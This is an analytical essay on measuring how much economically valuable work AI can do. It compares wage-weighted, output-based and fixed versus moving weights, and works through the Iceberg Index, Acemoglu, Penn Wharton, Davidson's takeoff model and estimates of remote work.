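To check the index against real use, the team compared states' scores with how much people there use Anthropic's Claude. When they sorted the states into three groups by each measure, 69% of states landed in the same group, compared with about a third expected by chance. But this test used a narrower index of computing and technology jobs, which gives 2.2% of wage value, so the result provides little support for the 11.7% figure.

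Press coverage often changed the denominator from wages to jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that AI could do work equal to "nearly 12% of U.S. jobs". Project Iceberg's FAQ, which is also titled *The Iceberg Index*, says that a score of 12% refers to wage value, "not 12% of jobs", and doesn't predict job losses. The two shares can differ considerably. In the example economy, AI that could do all of the clerks' work and nothing else would cover 11.5% of wages but 15% of workers.

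*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, avoids this confusion by giving both figures. It estimates that AI could eliminate 2.7 million to 19.5 million American jobs and $200 billion to $1.5 trillion in income, or 2% to 15% of all wages and salaries. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, the average lost job pays about $75,000 a year. The Iceberg figures imply average pay of about $62,000, which again suggests that AI affects well-paid work more.

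Other critics object to how such studies judge what AI can do. Gizmodo's *MIT Report Claims 11.7% of U.S. Labor Can Be Replaced* pointed out that people constantly work outside their job descriptions and deal with unusual situations, and said it was unclear how the model accounts for this. In Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the researchers Yin, Vu and Persico call it "circular" to have language models rate what language models can do. They were discussing exposure scores in general, but the Iceberg team used a language model to match tools to skills, and Bouquet and Sheffi used GPT-4's ratings. Yin and her colleagues recommend reporting results from several models. Mouchel and colleagues use seven, which protects against one model's quirks but not against mistakes all seven make.

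The share of American wages paid for work AI can do is 11.7% in the Iceberg Index and 66.3% in Bouquet and Sheffi's data. Both weight work by pay, so most of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as work AI can do, though they also cover somewhat different sets of workers.

### Do wages measure the worth of work?

Wages depend on more than how useful the work is. Bouquet and Sheffi themselves call wages an imperfect yardstick that reflects "productivity, rents, sorting, and institutions". Rents here are pay above what it would take to keep someone in the job, and sorting means different kinds of people end up in different jobs. Critics of wage weights usually point to scarcity, bargaining power, licensing and discrimination.

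Of these, scarcity is the least serious problem for the Charter's phrase. If few people can repair a certain machine, an hour of their time is worth more to a factory than an hour of work that anyone could do. Most people would call that economic value. The phrase doesn't refer to social value or to what workers deserve, so it still fits even if it seems unfair that the repairer earns more than a nursery worker.

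The other three are harder to defend. A union can raise pay without changing the work, and an employer with no local competitors can lower it. A licence may show that an electrician can work safely, but licensing can also keep out competent people and raise prices. If an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work, wage weights count her hour for less than his, and it would be absurd to credit AI with less work for doing her job than for doing his.

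The main reply is that wages are the observable price of labour, which employers have paid and government surveys record in great detail. An employer who pays $60 for an hour of analysis presumably expects at least $60 of benefit from it, or would stop paying. Researchers who use the same wage data will get the same weights, but they may never agree if they try to judge the true worth of nursing and advertising. What buyers would have been willing to pay is a separate quantity and much harder to measure.

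Weighting by hours instead of wages also involves a judgement about value, since it gives the same result as weighting by wages would if everyone earned the same hourly wage. That may be a reasonable way to value people's time, but it is probably a less accurate estimate of economic value than wages are.

It also matters which jobs have distorted pay. If discrimination holds down pay in care work, which AI is bad at, wage weights make AI's share look too large. If licensing pushes up the pay of electricians, whose work AI is also bad at, wage weights make AI's share look too small.

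In the example economy, AI's share weighted by wages is 52.4%, close enough to one half that errors in the wage figures could change the answer. The share would fall to one half if shop and care workers earned about $26.70 an hour instead of $15, an increase of 78%, or if analysts and managers earned about 26% less than assumed. The first error would be enormous, but the second is easier to imagine. When the result is this close, anyone who relies on wages should do this calculation before announcing that AI has passed the threshold.

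Another problem is that wages are paid for whole jobs, while AI often does only some of the tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi give every hour in an occupation the same pay and say that this isn't an estimate of what each task is worth. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends half her time in court and half filing documents, which a clerk would do for $25 an hour. If AI can do only the filing, this method credits it with 50% of her pay. But if filing is worth $25 an hour, her court work must be worth $175 an hour for the average to be $100, and the filing accounts for just 12.5% of the value.

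If AI tends to be better at the cheaper parts of well-paid jobs, the wage-bill share will be too high, even if every salary is fair. Pricing each task at what a specialist would charge for it would help, but wage surveys record pay by job, not by task.

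## Labour income or total output

Even accurate wage weights cover only the income that goes to workers. If the example economy's value added is $250,000 a week and its workers receive $130,000, the labour share is 52%. Most of the other $120,000 pays for buildings, machines, software and land.

AI can do the work behind $68,150 of weekly pay, which is 52.4% of the wage bill but only 27.3% of output. The two figures are connected:

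share of output = share of wage bill × labour share

To reach half of output, or $125,000, AI would have to be able to do the work behind 96% of all pay. AI that could do every job in the economy would score 100% with the earlier denominators but only 52% with this one, because total output includes income that nobody earns by working, which doesn't count towards AI's share.

Housing is an example of output that involves little work. People who own their homes don't pay rent, but statisticians add to GDP an estimate of what they would pay a landlord, called imputed rent. Otherwise GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the house she was renting, even though she went on living in it. Almost none of this rent pays for anyone's labour, so it makes the total larger without adding work that AI could do.

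### The American labour share

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab, a job site's research arm, puts the share in the early 1950s at 65%. If AI could do half of all work in both periods, weighted by pay, the pay for that work would have equalled 32.5% of business output then and would equal 26.5% now.

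The 53.0% figure excludes farms, government, nonprofit organisations and owner-occupied housing. It includes the self-employed, whose income is partly pay and partly a return on what they own, such as a plumber's van. They have no reason to separate the two, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that their hourly pay is the same as that of employees in their sector.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic income* covers the whole economy but counts only employees' compensation as labour income, which was 50.9% of gross domestic income in 2025. Gross domestic income measures the same output as GDP by adding up the incomes from producing it. The two labour shares are similar but leave out different things.

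Other definitions give very different results. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, wages and salaries alone were 42.8% of gross domestic income in 2024, supplements such as employers' pension contributions were another 9.1%, and self-employed income was 7.0%. Depreciation, the loss of value as buildings and equipment wear out or become outdated, was 16.5% in the same data. Subtracting depreciation from gross output gives net output.

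| What counts as labour income | Share of gross output | Share of net output |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 42.8% | 51.3% |
| All employee compensation | 51.9% | 62.2% |
| Employee compensation and all self-employed income | 58.9% | 70.5% |

These figures date from December 2025, and the bureau has since revised employee compensation for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. Under the narrowest definition of labour income, AI could do every employee's job and still not reach half of gross output. To reach half of net output under the broadest definition, it would need to do the work behind about 71% of labour income.

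The best figure for employees and the self-employed together probably lies between the last two rows, since only part of self-employed income is pay for work. Net output is a better guide to living standards because output used to replace worn-out equipment isn't available to consume. But GDP is a gross measure, so a threshold of "half of GDP" refers to gross output.

Published estimates can be converted in the same way. Bouquet and Sheffi found that 66.3% of pay in their sample went to tasks that a language model could speed up. If the rest of the workforce is similar, pay for those tasks equals only about 28% of gross output, counting wages and salaries alone.

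### Counting equipment with the workers who use it

Another method weights each sector by its total value added. If AI can do 80% of the work in a sector, it gets credit for 80% of the sector's output, including the part that pays for equipment. In the example economy, suppose each group works in a separate sector. Half of the $120,000 goes to the owners of trucks, cranes and land in building and transport, and the other four sectors split the rest equally.

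| Group | Weekly pay | Other income in the sector | Value added | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | $24,000 | $15,000 | $39,000 | $3,900 |
| Managers and professionals | $50,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 | $3,250 |
| Clerks | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Shop and care workers | $13,500 | $15,000 | $28,500 | $950 |
| Builders and drivers | $27,500 | $60,000 | $87,500 | $3,500 |

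AI's share of total output is now 44.7%. A builder or driver earns $1,100 a week, less than half of an analyst's $2,400, but counts for almost as much because of their sector's expensive equipment. If the analysts' sector received the $60,000 instead, perhaps to pay for data centres, and building and transport received $15,000, AI's share would be 57.3%. If other income were proportional to pay in every sector, the share would be 52.4%, the same as for the wage bill.

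The argument for this method is that equipment often produces nothing without someone to run it. A crane lifts nothing without an operator, so AI that could replace the operator would make all of the crane's output possible. But the building site would still need the crane. The method also has no way to assign imputed rent, because owner-occupied housing has no workforce.

### Hulten's theorem

The share of output matters most to economists who estimate how much AI will raise productivity. They often use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of it to AI:

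productivity gain ≈ s × c

Here s is the share of GDP from the tasks AI affects, and c is the average fraction by which AI cuts their cost. The gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. If accounting makes up 5% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 1%, because the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources.

Hulten showed that when the savings are small and markets work well, it makes little difference whether firms use those resources to buy more accounting or the accountants move to other work, because the last dollar spent on accounting is then worth about as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. This approximation gets worse as the savings grow.

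The share and the saving must refer to the same costs. Suppose AI cuts labour costs by 25% on tasks that account for 10% of the wage bill. That saves 2.5% of wages, but only 1.3% of output if the labour share is 52%. Applying the 25% saving to 10% of GDP instead would give a productivity gain of 2.5%, almost twice the true figure.

### Two estimates of exposed income

Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of labour income goes to tasks exposed to AI, and that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same general approach in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* but put the exposed share at 40%. It projected that AI would make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

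Both estimates use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task AI could complete at high quality. These are separate from their ratings of time savings. They sorted tasks into five categories and gave each category a score, but Acemoglu and Penn Wharton turned the categories into weights differently:

| How much of the task AI could do | Score from Eloundou and colleagues | Acemoglu's weight | Penn Wharton's weight |
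|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task. Since he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half, he left out the whole middle category. Penn Wharton included it with a weight of 0.7, the midpoint of the category's range. Using the original scores as weights instead gives 38%. Adding the tasks where AI could do less than half, with a weight of 0.25, raises Penn Wharton's estimate to 48%.

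Penn Wharton's weights follow the original categories more closely, but Acemoglu's narrower count is closer to the Charter's standard. If AI can do 60% of a task, a person still has to do the rest, so the system is hardly "highly autonomous" at that task. By the same ratings, AI could do all the work in only about 1% of American jobs. Like other exposure estimates, Penn Wharton's 40% includes work that AI only helps people do faster.

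Both the 20% and the 40% are shares of labour income, so the denominator doesn't explain the difference between them. But Penn Wharton's summary presents the 40% as a share of GDP. Like Acemoglu, it assumes that exposed tasks account for the same share of GDP as of labour income. That would be true in the example economy if other income were proportional to pay, but in the real economy imputed rent alone makes it doubtful. Pay for exposed work is only about a fifth of GDP (40% of the 50.9% that goes to employees).

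The assumption matters much less for the productivity forecast. Penn Wharton expects firms will find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of exposed tasks, which reduces the affected share of GDP from 40% to 9.2%. It then multiplies this by an average labour cost saving of 25% and by labour's share of the income from exposed tasks. With a labour share of 52%, the gain is about 1.2%. The forecast is higher in later decades because Penn Wharton expects the affected share to grow to about 15% and the saving to reach 40%.

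Multiplying by the labour share can cancel the error from using exposed work's share of wages as its share of GDP. Suppose exposed work earns 40% of wages and labour receives half of all income, so pay for exposed work is 20% of GDP. If exposed tasks use little equipment, so that workers get 80% of the income from them, the tasks account for only 25% of GDP. Multiplying an assumed GDP share of 40% by the economy's average labour share of 50% still gives the correct 20% for pay, so the productivity forecast would be unaffected even though the headline figure of 40% of GDP is wrong.

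### Thresholds based on output

A threshold such as "AI produces half of GDP" can mean several things. If it counts the pay people now receive for work AI could do, AI's share cannot exceed the labour share. If it counts what AI's owners earn, the result depends more on AI's price than on its abilities. Suppose firms in the example paid $10,000 a week for AI that did all $68,150 of automatable work. Before any other prices or jobs changed, AI's owners would receive 4% of output. If the threshold counts the output of firms that AI runs, it includes what their buildings and machines contribute. A profit target, such as the one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, depends on one company's earnings.

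Other thresholds are based on growth. Researchers often use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some definitions require world output to grow by 20% or 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

AI could do tasks that account for more than half of the wage bill and still leave growth far below 30% a year. If AI did all of the automatable work in the example economy for free, Hulten's formula would give a productivity gain of 27.3%, or about 2.4% a year over ten years. The formula is only a rough guide to such a large change, but doing existing tasks more cheaply would clearly not sustain growth of 30% a year.

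The critique *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones, and argues that wider use of deep learning in research and development could double productivity growth. This is a serious objection to using Hulten's formula as a forecast, because research accounts for a small share of wages but can raise productivity throughout the economy. Penn Wharton also acknowledges that its projections leave out effects on innovation. But doubling productivity growth would still fall well short of the growth thresholds, since American output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947 and twice that is 4.4%.

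Output in the American nonfarm business sector rose by 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is strong evidence that AI has not yet transformed the American economy, but much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because growth also depends on whether people use AI and on many other things.

### Replacing work or changing the economy

Labour income is a better total than total output for the Charter's phrase, which compares AI with humans at work. Total output includes rent, which pays for the use of a building rather than for human work. Measured against total output, AI that could outperform people at every job would only just qualify as able to do "most" of the total, and under some definitions of the labour share it wouldn't qualify.

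Output is the better total for questions about how much AI could raise incomes or tax revenue. If legal work were only 1% of a country's output, AI that did all of it would have a limited direct effect on GDP. Output also takes account of savings on equipment. If AI scheduled deliveries so well that a company needed eight trucks instead of ten, the company could produce the same output with less capital. A share of the wage bill would include the dispatcher's work but leave out the saving on trucks.

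## Keeping the weights fixed or letting them move

Whether the total is labour income or output, its weights come from a particular year, and automation changes them. When machines take over work, its price and the wages paid for it usually fall, people move to other jobs, and new kinds of work appear. An analyst can keep the old weights or update them, and the same AI may account for more than half of the total under one method but not the other.

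In the example economy, AI can do the work behind $68,150 of the $130,000 weekly wage bill. If employers hand all of that work to AI and keep paying people $61,850 for the rest, AI's share is still 52.4% with the old weights. With the new weights, its share is zero because the wage bill now covers only work AI can't do, so AI would stop meeting the threshold once employers had fully adopted it.

Counting what employers spend on AI as well as on wages removes this absurdity. The weight of automated work then depends on how far its price falls and how much more of it people buy.

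### Price and quantity

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers replace one kind of work with another when relative prices change. If automated work gets 1% cheaper relative to human work, buyers increase the quantity of it, relative to human work, by about σ%. When σ is constant, multiplying the relative price by r multiplies the relative quantity by r^(−σ). Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of the two amounts spent changes by r × r^(−σ), which gives:

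new odds = old odds × r^(1 − σ)

The odds are spending on automated work divided by spending on human work. In the example they start at $68,150 ÷ $61,850, or 1.10. If AI does its part of the work for a tenth of what people charged, and wages for the rest stay the same, r is 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the new odds are 1.10 × 0.1^0.5, or 0.35. Automated work's share of spending is then 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 26%.

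| Elasticity | Automated work bought, relative to human work | Automated work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 26% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 52% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 92% |

The two kinds of work are complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. When one kind gets cheaper, buyers purchase more of it, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of spending falls. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and the cheaper kind's share rises.

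With an elasticity of 0.5, an 18% price cut lowers AI's share from 52.4% to one half. If the price fell to a tenth of its original level and AI then learned to do a third of the remaining human work, its share would exceed half again while the newly automated work kept its old price. Once that work also cost a tenth as much, the share would drop to about 40%. To stay above half at these prices, AI would need to be able to do more than 76% of the work, measured by the original weights.

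The formula simplifies by using one elasticity for every kind of work and every price. Buyers may want much more of something when it first becomes affordable, but hardly any more as its price falls further. The formula also ignores that some customers may keep paying people because they prefer to have a person do the work.

### Farms and cotton mills

Farming's weight in the American economy fell as machines improved. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farming employed 41% of the workforce in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Its share of GDP was 7.7% in 1930, 2.3% in 1970 and 0.7% in 2002. Tractors and combine harvesters made food much cheaper to produce, but people did not eat enough extra food to keep farming's share up. Rising incomes also contributed, because richer households spend a smaller share of their budget on food. The decline alone therefore doesn't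 measure the elasticity.

A machine that could do all farm work and nothing else would do 41% of American work using 1900 employment weights and about 2% using 2000 weights.

The opposite happened with British cotton. As mechanised spinning spread, the price of fine yarn fell from 38 shillings a pound in 1786 to less than 7 shillings by 1807. Yet the economic historian Nick Crafts estimated that cotton's share of the value added in British industry rose from 2.6% in 1770 to 22.4% in 1831. Buyers bought so much more cloth at the lower price that total spending on it grew. Many of them were abroad, so British mills were also taking business from spinners in other countries, which the small closed economy in the example can't do.

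Cotton's expansion didn't last. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) lists textiles, agriculture and mining as labour-intensive sectors where employment has since eroded. An industry can expand for a century and then lose jobs as farming did, so one historical case can't settle which elasticity to use for AI.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They call tasks "weak links" because, at elasticities below 1, a shortage of any one task limits total output, however abundant the others are. They base this choice on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Most of these studies find an elasticity below 1, and in the model the capital-labour elasticity is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

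They also point to computers. The share of income in American private business that went to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s. It then fell to 3.0%, even though firms were using vastly more computing power, because prices fell faster than use grew. Computers therefore became less important when measured by current weights, even as their use spread.

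But machines also take on new tasks, which pushes the share of income going to capital back up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, capital's share of private business income would now be close to zero instead of 42%. This estimate is much less reliable than the figures for computers, because they had ChatGPT judge which tasks had been automated in each decade, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

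*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds the same two opposing forces in a theoretical model when tasks are complements. When tasks are substitutes, both forces raise capital's share. So if AI's tasks complement human ones, AI's share at current weights grows only while it takes on new tasks fast enough to offset the falling price of the old ones.

Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. The price of the automated work falls to zero, and so does its share of spending. Matthew Barnett's estimate of the gain from automating remote work depends heavily on the same elasticity.

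Economists disagree about the number. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and reports published estimates both below and above 1. Jones co-wrote both papers, so he has used two values in one year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two camps' very different growth forecasts largely to how seriously they take weak links.

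Another dispute is about timing. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth won't accelerate greatly until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects this sooner and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti. If machines soon do every task, the choice of weights will matter only briefly. Until then, a low elasticity can make AI's current share look small even when AI can do a great deal.

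### Davidson's 2020 weights

Tom Davidson (2023) avoided the problem by fixing the weights. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he studied how quickly AI might go from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. He defines cognitive work as anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so it includes diagnosing a plumbing leak but not turning the wrench.

He weights each task by its share of the 2020 wage bill and keeps those weights fixed. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks can therefore do the tasks that earned 20% of the pay for cognitive work in 2020, however many tasks that is. The shorter *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* refers instead to each task's "share of output in 2020", which equals its share of pay only if capital income is proportional to pay across tasks.

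Davidson needed weights because AI will be able to do some tasks before others, and a plain count would ignore how much each task matters. He also wanted to measure what AI can do separately from its effect on the economy, since regulation or a shortage of machinery could hold back GDP long after the technology is ready. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model's median estimate of that time is 3.6 years, if the latter arrives before 2100.

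Fixed weights suit that measure. If the weights moved, the time from 20% to 100% would depend on wages and prices as well as on AI's progress, and AI would itself affect those wages and prices. Davidson adapts the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of rising water covering a landscape of human abilities. In his version, each task's area is proportional to its economic value in 2020 and stays fixed as the water rises.

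A fixed base also makes percentages easy to convert into money. Davidson takes world GDP to be about $100 trillion, with roughly half going to labour, so automating 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

He does allow for people changing jobs when he asks how many AI systems it would take to replace them. If AI takes over writing emails and people spend the time they save on coding, replacing them at coding takes more AI than before. The weight of coding stays at its 2020 level, but the amount of coding AI has to match goes up.

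### Work that didn't exist

A list of tasks from 2020 gives no weight to a job invented in 2030. Autor and colleagues measured how quickly such jobs accumulate, using the US Census Bureau's reference books of job titles that people write on their forms. The books contain about 30,000 titles in each decade. The researchers compared successive editions to find new ones, such as fingernail technician in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. They estimate that most American workers are now in specialties introduced since 1940.

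A task list from 1940 wouldn't necessarily miss most of today's work, because people cared for nails and wired buildings long before those job titles appeared. Autor and colleagues say that new work often involves new expertise in an old activity, or a niche that has grown. Entirely new activities, such as inventing aeroplanes, are rarer. The 1900 census listed Orville and Wilbur Wright as bicycle merchants, and the 1910 census listed them as aeroplane inventors.

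How quickly a list goes stale therefore depends on how broadly it describes each task. Jones and Tonetti can use the same set of tasks for their whole period because they define each one very broadly. Tilling the soil is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. But broad tasks are harder to rate, because an AI that could wire a house the way electricians did in 1940 might not be able to install solar panels.

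New work doesn't always replace the work that machines take over. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of what workers do and what they produce. Inventions that improved or extended an occupation's products, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, led to new job titles and more employment. Inventions that did the workers' tasks, such as automatic mail processing, reduced employment and created no new titles. The job-reducing effect seems to have grown since 1980 while the job-creating effect hasn't, though the researchers warn that their measures are too rough to be sure.

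Adding new jobs to the denominator lowers AI's share only if AI is worse at them than at existing work. If AI can do new jobs as soon as they appear, a fixed list will understate its share.

### How statistical offices update weights

Statistical offices face a similar choice when they measure inflation. A base-year index, or Laspeyres index, tracks the price of the same basket of goods every year. A current-year index, or Paasche index, compares the cost of today's basket with what it would have cost at the old prices. The two indexes diverge when buyers switch towards goods that have become cheaper.

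If we treat the employers in the example as buyers of work, the original $130,000 basket costs $68,665 after the price of automated work falls to a tenth of its old level, a drop of 47%. With an elasticity of 0.5, $100 spent on the new basket buys about $26 of automated work and $74 of human work. The same work would have cost about $333 at the old prices, so the current-year index shows a drop of 70%.

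Chained indexes compare each year only with the next, using weights from both, and multiply the results together. The weights never get far out of date, and new products can enter the index as they appear. American GDP statistics have used chained weights since 1996.

Chaining works well for rates of change, but AI's share is a level. It could be chained by adding up AI's new abilities each year at that year's weights. Suppose AI learns the first 52.4% of the work, the price of that work falls to a tenth, and AI then learns everything else. The total should now be 100%. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, the remaining work has grown to 74.2% of spending by the time AI learns it, so the total is 126.6%. With an elasticity of 2, the total is 60.7%. GDP statistics have a milder version of this problem, since their chained components don't add up exactly to the total.

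### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The model that Korinek and colleagues published through the Anthropic Institute uses both fixed and moving weights. To measure how much work AI affects, it weights each task by its share of pay in 2024, which they describe as the last year before the use of language models spread. It then lets spending shift between tasks as their costs change, using the same kind of formula as the one above. In this model, cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

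| At the start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, by 2024 weights | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |

These scenarios have no probabilities attached and leave out advances in robotics. The numbers of new tasks are also assumptions. For comparison, the researchers cite earlier work that found new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation until 2017.

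In the extreme scenario, pay per worker is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would be without AI, and 33.6% higher in all other occupations. Total pay hardly changes. The paper's figures imply that cognitive occupations' share of all pay would fall from about 60% at the start to about 41% by 2030. AI that could do all of the work in those occupations, and nothing else, would therefore cover more than half of economically valuable work using the 2024 weights, but not using the 2030 weights.

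### Contracts, forecasts and statistics

A contract should use fixed weights, so that both sides know in advance what would meet the threshold and neither can move it. With current weights and an elasticity below 1, an AI company with 52.4% of spending could avoid crossing the threshold by charging less. The contract should name the base year, the list of tasks and the source of the pay data. It should also say when a new base year will replace the old one, because if that decision is left until later, each side will know which year favours it.

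The same approach can be used in public policy. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) examines when AI could pay for broad public transfers, and deliberately holds the set of automatable tasks fixed. Its threshold therefore tests whether the transfers would be affordable even if AI never became able to automate more tasks and no new tasks appeared.

Whether a forecast should fix the weights depends on what it predicts. Forecasters can answer "Will AI be able to do half of all work, weighted by 2024 pay, by 2035?" without predicting wages, because the question is about AI's abilities. A forecast of jobs or incomes has to let the weights move, since their movement is much of what it predicts. It should also state the elasticity it assumes, because the same price cut can take AI's share to 26% or 92%.

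A statistical series that runs for decades needs its weights updated regularly, or it will describe an economy that no longer exists. The publishing office could revise the weights every few years, calculate the share with both old and new weights in each revision year, and also maintain a fixed-base version. If the current-weight share fell from 52% to 26% while the fixed-base share stayed at 52%, readers could tell that AI had become cheaper without becoming less capable.

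## Restricting the count to remote or cognitive work

The calculations so far include all paid work, from accounting to roofing. Many definitions and forecasts of AGI leave out physical work because software has improved much faster than robots. They do so in four ways that people often conflate, because all four keep most of an accountant's work and drop most of a roofer's.

Some studies count only jobs that a person could do entirely from home. This excludes everything a plumber does, even sending invoices. Others count any task that could be done from home, whatever the job, so they include the plumber's invoicing.

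Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts cognitive tasks, which include remote tasks and the thinking part of physical jobs. A plumber's cognitive tasks include "deciding what specific actions to take second by second", so the count excludes only the movement of the plumber's body. AI that met this standard could control a robot plumber if somebody built the body, so meeting the standard would take far more than the ability to do remote work.

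The fourth restriction is to non-physical occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running the system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition includes an accountant's invoicing but not a plumber's, assuming that plumbing is a physical occupation. It also excludes physical tasks within non-physical occupations, such as an accountant's visit to a warehouse to check the stock.

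A footnote to the same survey describes AGI differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition doesn't mention occupations, so the plumber's invoicing would count.

### How much work is remote?

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages, so on average they paid about 45% more than the other jobs.

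Dingel and Neiman started with O*NET's surveys of working conditions and ruled out an occupation if any answer made working from home implausible. For example, they excluded occupations in which most workers were outdoors every day, or in which the average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week. They then added up employment in the remaining occupations.

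The 37% is the share of jobs that people could do from home, but far fewer people did so before the pandemic. *The number of people who can telework is higher than was estimated* (Hicks, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which less than a quarter of full-time workers worked from home on an average day, typically for well under half of their hours. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, used a different method and got a similar share for Norway, about 38% of jobs. They asked online workers to read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and judge whether people could do them at home.

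In 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at tasks instead of jobs. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. Only 18% of occupations had their three most important tasks all labelled remote, and 13% had their top five all labelled remote.

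Barnett was surprised that these figures were so far below 37%. He attributes the gap to the pandemic, which changed people's standards. In April 2020, patients accepted video calls with doctors they would normally have expected to see in person. Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could do from home in an emergency, while Barnett wanted to know what AI could do through a computer.

Dingel and Neiman's figure is a share of jobs, while Barnett's 13% and 18% are shares of occupations, regardless of how many people work in each. Barnett's test is also stricter because it drops an occupation if even one of its top tasks has to be done in person, whereas Dingel and Neiman kept an occupation unless a survey answer ruled it out.

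Remote tasks tend to cluster in the same occupations. All five top tasks are remote in 13% of occupations. If each task had a 34% chance of being remote, regardless of the others in the job, that share would be about 0.5%. But many remote tasks are in jobs that also involve physical work, so a count of fully remote jobs misses them.

The largest estimate comes from Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), which divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording describes the intelligence sector as things people can do virtually, "purely through information processing". According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, the sector's size depends on whether one measures it by telework, the need to use a keyboard, or the share of manual occupations.

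| What counts | Size in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs people can do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages | Dingel and Neiman |
| Remote tasks | 34% of the tasks in O*NET | Epoch AI |
| Purely digital tasks | 48.9% of labour time | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga |
| Intelligence sector | 56% to 70% of the economy | Kording and Marinescu |

Cognitive tasks in Davidson's sense include all remote tasks, so they must be a larger category, but labour surveys don't show how much larger because they don't divide an hour of plumbing into cognitive and physical work. The number of non-physical occupations depends on what "primarily" means for jobs such as nursing and teaching.

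If remote work is less than half of all work, AI could do all of it and still not do most work. By the first three estimates in the table, AI would need at least some physical abilities to meet the Charter's standard. By Kording and Marinescu's estimate, AI could meet it without robots.

### Three scales for each task

The separate ratings that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga gave each task for judgement, physical demands and rules are scores from 0 to 4, where a higher score means a greater obstacle to using AI:

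| Score | Cognitive complexity | Deployment difficulty | Regulatory restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Purely digital | None |
| 1 | Following a procedure | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | Customers expect a professional |
| 2 | Judgement that depends on context | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or liability |
| 3 | Specialist expertise | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | A law limits the task to licensed people |
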